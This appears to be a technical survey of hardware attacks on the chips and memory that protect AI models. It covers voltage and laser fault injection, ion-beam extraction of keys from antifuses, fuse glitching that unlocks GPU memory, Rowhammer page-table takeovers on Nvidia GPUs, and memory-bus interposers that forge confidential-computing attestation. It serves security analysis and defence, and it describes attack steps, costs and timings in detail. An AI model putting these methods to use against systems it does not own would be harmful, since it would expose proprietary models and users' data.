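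Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip an instruction in the code that restarts the chip, so the chip ran a program without checking its signature. The code that receives the restart command had protection against faults, but the function it calls did not. Kévin Courdesses used a laser to make the chip check the signature of one piece of data and then run another. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking part of its memory.

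The glitch detectors did not prevent these attacks. Hextree found that even at their most sensitive setting, the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can avoid detection by disturbing only a small part of the chip. Raspberry Pi says it had overestimated how effective its detectors were, how much laser attacks cost, and how difficult it was to cause several faults reliably. Later revisions of the chip fixed the vulnerabilities used in the four fault attacks.

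### Reading a key with an ion beam

The other successful entry, from the security firm IOActive, reads the key directly from the antifuses. One supplier had called it "virtually impossible" to detect the state of antifuse memory by physical attack. The RP2350 keeps its program in separate flash, which is easy to copy, so if the developer has encrypted the program, only the key protects the model from theft.

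Zonenberg and colleagues dissolved the chip's package with acid, polished away the upper layers and scanned the antifuses with a focused ion beam, which deposits positive charge. The charge drains away through the permanent connection in a programmed antifuse, making the contact above it look bright, but builds up in an unprogrammed one, making the contact look dark. The contrast was strong enough for software to read the bits from the images.

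Working out where each bit was stored took three days and two practice chips. After that, an attacker needs one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours with the beam. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university lab may rent one for about $200 an hour, or twice that with an operator. The older method, cutting out and imaging individual antifuses, would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key.

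The ion-beam method can't read each bit separately, because antifuses in this chip share contacts in pairs and a contact looks bright if either antifuse is programmed. Suppose four bits of a key are 1010. If their partners are all 0, the image also shows 1010. If the partners are 0110, the image shows 1110, and the attacker can't tell which 1s belong to the key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect many products to store one key in each section of memory and leave the rest blank, which would let an attacker read the whole key.

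Developers can prevent this by storing the opposite of each bit in its partner, so that every contact looks bright. But a more refined attack might read the two antifuses separately. Raspberry Pi therefore suggests spreading each secret over a larger block of paired bits and calculating the key from the whole block.

Zonenberg and colleagues also recommend giving each device its own key. This limits the damage if the secret is a password or an identity, but an attacker who wants the neural network needs to decrypt only one copy.

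### The Nvidia chip in Tesla's Autopilot

Bittner and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, attacked the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. The chip combines several processors with a GPU. One small processor starts first, and its boot code checks the software that runs next.

The boot code includes a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing. The loader accepts a program through a serial port and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking a signature. In chips for sale, the fuses are set so that the boot code skips the loader. The researchers found the fuse check in a part of the boot code they could read freely. A single wrong jump during the check was enough to start the loader.

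They first succeeded after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once they knew when to glitch, they could start the loader within ten seconds, and usually within two. They then copied the protected boot code and its keys, and decrypted the next stage of Nvidia's software. They say an attacker could use the same access to decrypt software that product makers add later. Product makers' neural networks would also be exposed if the same keys protected them.

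The glitch doesn't permanently change the chip, but an attacker could hide a small circuit board in the device to repeat it at every start. Bittner and colleagues cite a precedent, an implant that the group Team Xecuter made for the Nintendo Switch, a games console with the previous generation of the chip.

In a car, such an implant could let someone run altered driving software, but the researchers worked on a development board, not a car.

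Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable. It said all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The weakness is in permanent boot code, so an ordinary software update can't easily remove it.

### From an 8 GB mining card to an 80 GB accelerator

Nvidia introduced the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It contains the GA100, the same chip used in the A100. The GA100 has 128 compute units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The A100 uses 108 of them, and the mining card uses 70. The 8 GB version of the card has 80 GB of memory, but nine-tenths of it is disabled.

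Chipmakers often disable parts of a chip, as Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. Some parts are defective, and disabling them lets the manufacturer sell a chip it would otherwise throw away. Others work, but the manufacturer disables them to sell a cheaper product without undercutting an expensive one. Both reasons may apply to the CMP 170HX.

Owners could already recover much of the memory with software. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a September 2026 talk, described an attack on the card's encrypted firmware. Nvidia's encryption turned identical blocks of data into identical scrambled blocks, so the empty space at the end of each file produced a repeating pattern. This helped the researchers guess a weak key that Nvidia used for test versions. They could then read the code, where they found a memory error that let them run their own program and gave the card 64 GB of usable memory.

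The mining card had fuse limits, although Krohn concluded that its limits came from firmware, not fuses or defects, because A100 test hardware showed the same limits when it ran the card's firmware. That result proves firmware can impose the limits, but it doesn't rule out fuse limits on the mining card as well.

Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, removed those limits too. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA* that the GA100 has 16,384 fuse elements. Some control which parts of the chip work, and others prevent later changes. A brief voltage glitch at start-up made the fuse controller misread its protection settings, and it then accepted new fuse values, which are permanent.

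Blowing more fuses can remove a restriction, even though a blown fuse can't be repaired. As a simplified example, if blowing fuse A disables a block of memory and blowing fuse B cancels the effect of fuse A, anyone who gets past the write protection can blow fuse B to re-enable the memory. Kate argues that in a secure design, blowing a fuse should only add restrictions, but some of Nvidia's fuses remove them.

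Leong (2026) reports in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* that the glitching board cost $8 to $10 to build. The attack also requires soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated restarts, and a mistake can ruin the card.

| | Mining card as sold | After software unlock | After changing fuses | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards | 80 GB in the larger version |
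| Compute units | 70 | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | About 50 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |

The tenth card had only 64 GB of working memory, so changing its fuses gave it no more memory than the software unlock did. Ten cards are too few to predict what a buyer will get. Even if they were a random sample, the true share with 80 GB could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

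Kate checked the memory by writing and reading data throughout it and by running language models. Other owners have since repeated the attack. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hobbyist who reached 80 GB and 126 compute units after nearly 15 hours, with help from AI coding tools. Others failed while programming the fuses.

The extra memory makes room for larger language models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at eight bits per weight, so it fits into 80 GB but not 64 GB. It also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

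### Is it faster than an A100?

The modified card was 18% faster than the A100 in Kate's test, but Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, objects that this claim rests on a single benchmark. The result is plausible because the tested card had 124 working compute units, 15% more than an A100, which explains most of the difference.

The benchmark measures ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but neural networks do most of their multiplications on the much faster Tensor Cores. Popular AI points out that Tensor Cores and language models need their own tests.

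A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, shows why. On cards with only the software unlock, the Tensor Cores reached 163 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic but only 44 trillion in 8-bit. On an A100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. The software unlock evidently left a restriction on the arithmetic that 8-bit quantized networks use. Kate's published benchmark doesn't show whether changing the fuses removes that restriction on the Tensor Cores.

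Memory speed often limits how fast a language model produces text, and the modified card has no clear advantage there. It read 1,883 GB a second in Kate's test, while Nvidia advertises 1,935 GB a second for the PCIe version of the 80 GB A100. The modified card is therefore probably about as fast as an A100 at producing text, rather than 18% faster.

Connecting two A100 cards through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, required further changes to the circuit board and a way around a firmware check, according to Antipov. Kate has not tested the function that divides one GPU among several users, or the circuits for decoding video and images.

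### What fuses can enforce

Kate's attack got past the circuit that reads the fuses and controls changes to them, and then blew more fuses. It didn't restore any that were already blown. The owner of a card can disturb that circuit as often as they like. Any limit that depends on disabling working hardware has this weakness, including one meant to satisfy export controls.

Leaving hardware out is safer than including it and locking it. The 10 GB version of the mining card carries only about 40 GB of memory. Owners found a setting that made it report 80 GB, but programs froze or failed when they tried to use more than about 40 GB.

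Kate tested only the GA100, so her work doesn't show whether newer Nvidia data-centre chips have the same flaw. Nvidia has said that it added countermeasures, but it was referring to Tegra chips. Kate says that another researcher found the vulnerability independently, and that she reported it to Nvidia's product security team before publishing.

The unlock also doesn't expose anyone's model or data. It lets owners do more with their own cards, and the manufacturer loses the chance to charge more for the same chip.

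### Defences against glitches

A chip can monitor its supply voltage and shut down if the voltage changes suddenly. Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another, so a glitch on one supply doesn't also disable its monitor. Bittner and colleagues consider this promising but warn that some glitches may still escape detection. Some glitches did escape the RP2350's detectors.

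For existing Tegra products, Nvidia suggested that manufacturers make the power connections harder to reach with metal shields and tough resin, or build capacitors into the circuit board to smooth voltage changes. These measures slow an attacker, but someone who needs to break only one chip can move it to a board designed for the attack.

Boot code can also make a single fault less useful to an attacker. If one bit decides whether a chip is locked, misreading that bit unlocks it. If the chip instead unlocks only when it reads an exact pattern, such as 10100110, a fault that turns every bit into 0 or every bit into 1 leaves it locked. The code can also check important decisions twice and count its steps to detect any it skipped. Bittner and colleagues found most of these measures in leaked boot code for an updated version of the Tegra X1, but not in the X2.

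Cullen's attack worked only because a safeguard's check word also happened to be a dangerous group of settings. The same fault would have been much less useful if the check word had meant "everything locked".

Disabling features a product doesn't need is often the cheapest protection. RP2350 developers can block Muench's attack by disabling one kind of restart, and Hextree's by disabling the loader that installs programs over USB. But without the loader, the maker can't update firmware over USB, which it may need to do to fix the next flaw.

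## Flipping bits in graphics-card memory

Voltage glitches, lasers and electromagnetic pulses require equipment close to the chip. Rowhammer is also a physical effect, but an attacker can cause it just by running an ordinary program on the target machine. A program that reads one row of memory very often can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change.

Since 2025, researchers have used Rowhammer on Nvidia graphics cards to ruin neural networks, read their weights and take control of the host computer. In August 2026, a team at the University of Toronto took over a computer despite having turned on the card's error correction, the defence Nvidia had recommended. All the published attacks are on workstation and consumer cards. Tests on data-centre GPUs with a different kind of memory have found no bit flips.

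### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory and a graphics card's memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit in its own cell, a tiny capacitor whose charge determines whether the bit is 0 or 1. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly. GDDR6, the memory in most of the cards discussed here, refreshes each row of cells every 32 milliseconds.

The cells form rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read anything in a row, the chip must first activate the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. One activation does no harm, but thousands of them before the next refresh can drain a weak cell until the chip reads the wrong value. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUThor* that the first bit flips on four Nvidia cards took between 12,300 and 15,800 activations.

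Modern memory chips have a defence called target row refresh, which gives an extra refresh to the neighbours of rows that a program activates unusually often. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the row next to their target.

Only some cells are weak enough to flip, so attackers first search the memory for them, then try to get the victim's data stored there.

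### From server memory to graphics cards

The first Rowhammer attacks on neural networks targeted ordinary server memory. DeepHammer (2020) searched for the bits in a network that would do the most damage if flipped, then flipped a chain of them to destroy its accuracy. In 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues showed with OneFlip that a single flip can plant a backdoor.

Graphics cards were harder to attack because their memory and processors work differently. The attacker has to bypass the card's caches, which would otherwise serve repeated reads without accessing the memory, and work out which addresses belong to neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar solved both problems in *GPUHammer* (2025) and flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with two flips in each memory bank they tested.

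One of those flips cut a network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Floating-point weights are much more vulnerable to a single flip than 8-bit integer ones. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do.

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising owners to switch on error-correcting code, or ECC, which stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair some flips. The advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stopped the attack, but on the A6000 it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow neural networks by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud companies were still renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

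### Why page tables matter more than weights

Each program uses its own virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical ones. The table records where each of the program's pages (blocks of memory) is in physical memory. One program can't read another's data because its own page table doesn't point there. Nvidia GPUs keep these tables in graphics memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

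Suppose the attacker's page A is in physical block 5, so its page-table entry holds 0101, which is 5 in binary. If the top bit flips, the entry becomes 1101, and page A now points to block 13. The attacker has already arranged for block 13 to contain another of their own page tables, so writing to page A changes that table. They can make its entry for page B point to block 2, read page B to see what block 2 contains, then change the entry to 3, and so on through the whole memory.

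A single bit flip in a page table can let an attacker read and write everything on the card, whereas flipping a bit in a weight changes only one number in one network, and the attacker can't choose the new value. Storing weights as integers doesn't protect against the page-table attack.

In April 2026, three groups published attacks of this kind. GDDRHammer and GPUBreach corrupt page-table entries. Wan's GeForge attack works one level higher, making the GPU use a forged page table. It also worked on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

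GPUBreach searched six banks of an A6000 and found 34 weak bits, nine of them in positions that would be useful in a page table. Finding each useful bit took about three hours on average. After that, taking control of the card's memory took less than 20 seconds.

In one attack, they used this control to change a single instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that multiplies matrices for neural networks. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. A checksum of the weights would not detect this attack because it leaves the weights unchanged.

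They also copied the weights of language models with about seven billion parameters in a minute and a half, far less time than attacks that measured chips' emissions needed for much smaller networks. They used the copied weights only to identify which of four model families each model came from. Rebuilding a working model would also require working out how the data fits together. In another test, they stole a short-lived encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

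### From the card to the whole computer

A page-table entry also records whether a page is in graphics memory or in the computer's main memory. An attacker who controls the table can therefore point the GPU at main memory, where the operating system keeps its own data. A circuit called the IOMMU is meant to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory each device can reach.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the computer only if the IOMMU is off. BIOS settings leave it off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

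GPUBreach gets around the IOMMU through Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the card. The driver exchanges messages with the GPU in a part of main memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU use. The driver didn't check the length given in these messages, so a false length made it overwrite its own memory. The researchers used this flaw to gain root access, or full control of the computer. They assumed the attacker had already learned some of the operating system's memory addresses through another side channel.

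Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where Nvidia's driver used data from the GPU without checking it. Nvidia can fix this in software by adding the checks. That would block this route to the computer, but the attacker would still control the card and any models on it.

### How error correction works and fails

The usual kind of ECC can repair one flipped bit and detect two. A small version stores the data 1011 as 0110011. The data is in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, while positions 1, 2 and 4 contain check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in one group:

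- Group 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

An eighth bit, in this case 0, makes the total number of 1s even.

Each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. Position 5, for example, is in groups 1 and 4. If that bit flips, the count of 1s in each of those groups becomes odd, and adding 1 and 4 gives the position to repair.

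| Positions flipped | Groups that become odd | Total number of 1s | What the circuit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Repairs position 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | Even | Reports an error it can't repair |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | "Repairs" position 7, which was correct |

In this example, three flips produce the same pattern as one flip in position 7. The circuit then flips a fourth bit and reports a successful repair, but the data has changed from 1011 to 0110.

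Nvidia hasn't published its error-correcting code. From the code's behaviour, the GPUThor researchers concluded that it uses eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data and can detect any two flips. These conclusions can't both be exactly right. With eight check bits for 16 bytes, some double flips would look like single ones, and detecting them all takes nine.

*ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that Rowhammer can defeat ECC in DDR4 server memory. Graphics cards seemed safer because researchers had produced so few bit flips on them.

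### Why GPUThor produces so many more flips

Earlier attacks on GPUs used most of their activations on decoy rows. In GPUHammer, the row next to the target received about 17,000 activations between refreshes, barely enough to flip the weakest cells. Activating it more often was difficult because the GPU merges many repeated requests for the same row into one.

GPUThor gets around this merging. The researchers also found that target row refresh acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. This leaves more time to concentrate on the important row, which received up to 110,000 activations between refreshes.

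The table compares the attacks on the A6000. Apart from GPUThor's, the flip counts come from each attack's own paper.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Works with ECC on | Takes over the computer with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes |

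If flips land at random, the number of double flips, meaning two in the same 16-byte block, grows with the square of the total number of flips. A bank in the A6000 contains about 8.4 million of these blocks. At GDDRHammer's rate of 95 flips per bank, a double flip would occur about once in every five cards. At GPUThor's rate of 14,311, it would occur about 12 times in every bank. GPUThor found an average of 13, so chance explains most of the double flips. Nvidia's advice to use ECC was reasonable for the earlier attacks, but it depended on flips staying rare.

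With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, or about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until a reset. If each recovery took about 18 minutes, as in one study of cloud GPUs, an attacker could keep the card out of service for almost a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card flagged itself for replacement. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could cause these errors deliberately to claim a new card under warranty.

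They took over the computer in two ways. The first uses a double flip in a page table. The card detects the error but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, which can use the corrupted table in the meantime. That is long enough for an attacker to gain root access, but only if the IOMMU is off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions that this attack could use.

The second uses a triple flip, which ECC mistakes for a single one. Execution therefore continues, giving the attacker time to use GPUBreach's route through the driver, which works with the IOMMU on. The evidence is weaker because the researchers found only one triple flip with ECC on, but they searched only four of the card's 384 banks, so a full search might well find more.

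Both attacks need preparation. With ECC on, finding suitable bits without crashing the card took about four days, although the final attack took less than two minutes. The researchers also assumed that nobody else was using the card.

### Which cards GPUThor took over

Press reports disagree about how many cards GPUThor took over with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack gave root access on all four cards. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) says it did so only on the A6000. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article on Kaspersky's website, says the researchers didn't manage to run code of their choice at all.

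The Hacker News is right that the paper reports root access with ECC on, but only on the A6000, which the researchers owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud company that didn't let them switch ECC on.

| Card | Flips in four banks, GPUHammer's method | Flips in four banks, GPUThor | Double flips in 16 bytes | Time to take over page tables, ECC off | Computer taken over, ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
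| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 1.1 minutes | Yes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 0.6 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |

All the flip counts in the table are from tests with ECC off. The Next Web presents the total of 387 double flips as a result with ECC on, which is another mistake.

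With ECC on, the A5000 would probably be easier to attack than the A6000. It had almost six times as many double flips, and it was the only card with triple flips in the tests without ECC. The researchers estimate that it would crash about every 20 minutes. The A4500 and A4000 had far fewer double flips, so they may resist an attack for longer.

### Memory that resisted

The researchers also tried GPUThor on rented cards with other chips and memory, testing one gigabyte of each. None of these produced a flip:

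- **GDDR6:** the A10, the laptop RTX 3080, the L4, the L40 and several newer workstation cards from Nvidia's Ada generation.
- **GDDR6X:** the RTX 4090.
- **HBM2:** the A30, a data-centre GPU.

The paper suggests that newer cards have better defences, but this doesn't explain the results for the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, which belong to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards and also use GDDR6. Differences between memory manufacturers may matter more, but the researchers couldn't identify the manufacturer on their rented cards.

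High-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters most for large AI systems because Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs use it. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100 with HBM. Nvidia also found none on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices it tested, according to CyberInsider.

These results don't show that HBM is immune. In 2023, Olgun and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip bits in HBM2 chips, though not in a graphics card. A hammering pattern designed for GDDR6 may be wrong for HBM. GPUHammer's results on the A6000 also seemed reassuring, but GPUThor later produced thousands of times as many flips on the same model of card.

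The GPUThor paper argues that triple flips would still allow a takeover on an A100, because its ECC has the same basic limit. The Next Web reasonably treats this as an open question. The argument assumes that an attacker can produce triple flips, but the tests on A100-type memory haven't produced any flips.

Crashing an A100 would also do less harm. According to NVIDIA's guide to memory errors, an uncorrectable error on an A100 or H100 affects only the program that encounters it. Newer memory, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, adds error correction inside the memory chips. The researchers expect several flips at once to defeat this correction too, but they haven't tested it.

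### Nvidia's new advice and stronger defences

The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026, and Nvidia published a new security notice on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, Nvidia advises owners to switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review how users share cards, and choose data-centre products where security matters most. OSG adds that ECC isn't a complete defence and that a driver update alone won't solve the problem.

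The notice says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the takeover of the computer. This is true of the double-flip attack, but the triple-flip attack worked with the IOMMU on. An IOMMU also doesn't protect other users' models and data on the card.

Monitoring the card's error counter can help because an attacker usually causes many correctable errors while searching for useful bits. But a triple flip looks like a successful repair, and the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Attackers can also use the counter to learn when a flip has occurred, since ordinary users can read it. Hiding the counter wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because programs take measurably longer when the card reports a repair.

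Nvidia could make page tables harder to attack by storing them away from users' data, so that a user's program can't activate the rows next to them. It could also attach a cryptographic checksum to each entry, which, unlike ECC, would detect a change no matter how many bits flipped. Neither measure would stop a Rowhammer attack from damaging a model's weights.

A more complete solution is for the memory to count how often programs activate each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before any bits can flip. Stronger ECC would also help, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Both would require new hardware, so they can't protect cards already in use. The safest way to use existing cards is to keep untrusted programs off them and avoid sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other.

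Anyone who follows that advice is at little risk from a stranger renting time on the same card. A program downloaded from the internet is still a risk, because it can attack from inside the machine without an interposer on the memory or other physical access. The researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack easier to repeat. The press reports from August and September describe the researchers' own tests and no attacks by criminals.

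## Tapping server memory to defeat confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

A customer who rents a GPU may need to protect their data from the machine's operator as well as from other customers. The operator can normally read everything on the machine, including the weights of a secret model and the questions people send it. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this by having the processor encrypt the customer's memory and sign a statement about the software it is running.

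In October 2025, researchers broke confidential computing on current Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted one of Intel's signing keys by reading the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. They then used the key to make unprotected AI workloads appear to be running on a protected Nvidia GPU. Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks.

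### What confidential computing promises

Cloud providers run each customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read the virtual machine's memory, but a trusted execution environment prevents this. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it and the customer controls the data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects only part of a program, called an enclave. Trusted execution environments are used for tasks such as training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*.

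Before sending any secrets, the customer also needs evidence that the protection is switched on, which attestation provides. The customer sends the machine a random number. The processor combines it with a hash of the software that started in the virtual machine, and signs both with a key. A certificate from the chipmaker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the expected software, the customer sends the model or the data.

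Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered a confidential mode since the Hopper generation. In this mode, the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU signs its own attestation. The GPU can't protect data before it arrives or stop an untrustworthy virtual machine from leaking the results. The customer therefore depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment for security outside the GPU. The design is also hard for outsiders to check because Nvidia has not published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece it together from scattered sources.

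### A model read from the connection to the GPU

The PCIe link between the processor and the GPU needs encryption because a model's weights pass through it. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded the traffic on this link and rebuilt whole networks from it. The attacker they considered was a company that licenses a model on a ready-made machine and wants to stop paying the yearly fee. The attack would work even if the machine's software were fully protected, because the company would only need to install a recording device between the processor and the GPU.

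Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and they contained no labels for the layer types. But each layer type runs its own small program on the GPU, and the processor sends that program over the same link. The researchers ran known networks to build a database matching each program to its layer type. They could then identify the layers of an unknown network and read its settings and weights from the remaining traffic.

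The attack worked on three Nvidia consumer cards and three networks, including a VGG and a ResNet. It required recording the classification of only one picture, and reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images. Bus traffic contains the actual weights, unlike a chip's noisy emissions.

Encrypting the link stops this attack, but it leaves the processor's own memory as a target.

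### How encrypted memory gives away repeated values

Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. In the toy example below, a program writes four values to one address, and an observer on the memory bus sees only the encrypted versions.

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Randomized encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
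| 1st | 3 | 9C | 9C |
| 2nd | 8 | 41 | 41 |
| 3rd | 3 | 9C | E7 |
| 4th | 3 | 9C | 05 |

Deterministic encryption, unlike randomized encryption, lets the observer see that the first, third and fourth values are the same. If they also know that the program always begins by writing 3, they can infer that 9C means 3 and read all three values without breaking the encryption.

These servers encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, which have far too many possible values to list. An observer can build a useful dictionary of ciphertexts only where a program chooses among a few known values, as cryptographic software often does.

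### From a dictionary to Intel's signing key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, used this weakness to extract a private signing key. An elliptic-curve signature on a message with hash z consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a secret number k for that one signature, derives r from it and calculates

s = (z + r · d) / k (mod n)

where d is the private key, n is a large public number and "mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to find the key:

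d = (s · k − z) / r (mod n)

Suppose n = 11, z = 4, r = 5 and s = 2, and the attacker has learned that k = 3. Then s · k − z = 2, so 5 × d must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. The private key d is 7, because 5 × 7 = 35 = 3 × 11 + 2.

To derive r, the program multiplies a point on a curve by k. To save time, it first prepares a table of small multiples of that point, then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. When the next four bits of k are 1011 (11 in decimal), the program uses entry 11.

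Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and looked up each entry the program used. Each match revealed a few more bits of k, and they needed to observe only one signature.

Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on the stolen key, which normally certifies only attestation keys that come from Intel's own protected software. With it, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any statement, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements but still received "UpToDate", the highest rating in Intel's checks.

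### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs physical access to install an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its socket, and must also control the server's operating system. A server with TDX has at least 16 memory channels, but the researchers' equipment could monitor only one. They changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and to make the processor fetch it from memory instead of its cache. A dishonest operator already has this control, unlike a thief who has only physical access.

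The attack cost much less than experts had assumed. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, who observed which memory addresses a program used because the processor doesn't encrypt them. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on old, second-hand laboratory equipment, and the engineer at Ritual estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The old equipment couldn't keep up with DDR5, the memory in current servers, so the researchers had to slow the memory down, which an alert user might notice.

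Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It doesn't hide the signals on the wires, so the researchers could still extract signing keys from a standard cryptographic library in a protected virtual machine, but they forged attestations only for Intel's systems.

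### Borrowing another GPU's attestation

TEE.fail worked without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. An Nvidia attestation wasn't tied to one virtual machine, so the researchers could present one from a different computer as their own.

Suppose a customer wants to run a private language model on machine A, whose operator is dishonest. The operator also has access to machine B, which contains a genuine GPU in confidential mode. When the customer sends a random number, machine A passes it to machine B and returns the signed answer. The signature is valid and the random number is correct, but the model runs on an unprotected GPU in machine A, where the operator can copy it.

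The processor's attestation would normally prevent this trick by showing that the virtual machine is running approved software, which checks the GPU that is actually attached. If the operator can forge the processor's attestation as well, the customer has no trustworthy evidence left. Tying each GPU attestation to one virtual machine would make borrowing harder, but the customer would still have to rely on the processor to identify that virtual machine.

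Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two applications built with dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* says the stolen keys compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. They do undermine the guarantee to the customer, but the GPU's own protection still works on a machine whose attestation is genuine.

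### Interposers that change what the processor reads

TEE.fail followed two attacks on older DDR4 memory, both published about a month earlier. WireTap, from largely the same researchers, also read encrypted values and extracted an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer, which makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros.

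The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), described their attack and Battering RAM as complementary, saying that WireTap mainly broke confidentiality while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity, the protection against unauthorised changes.

DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that instead makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it.

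| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Hardware cost | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted values | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted values | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
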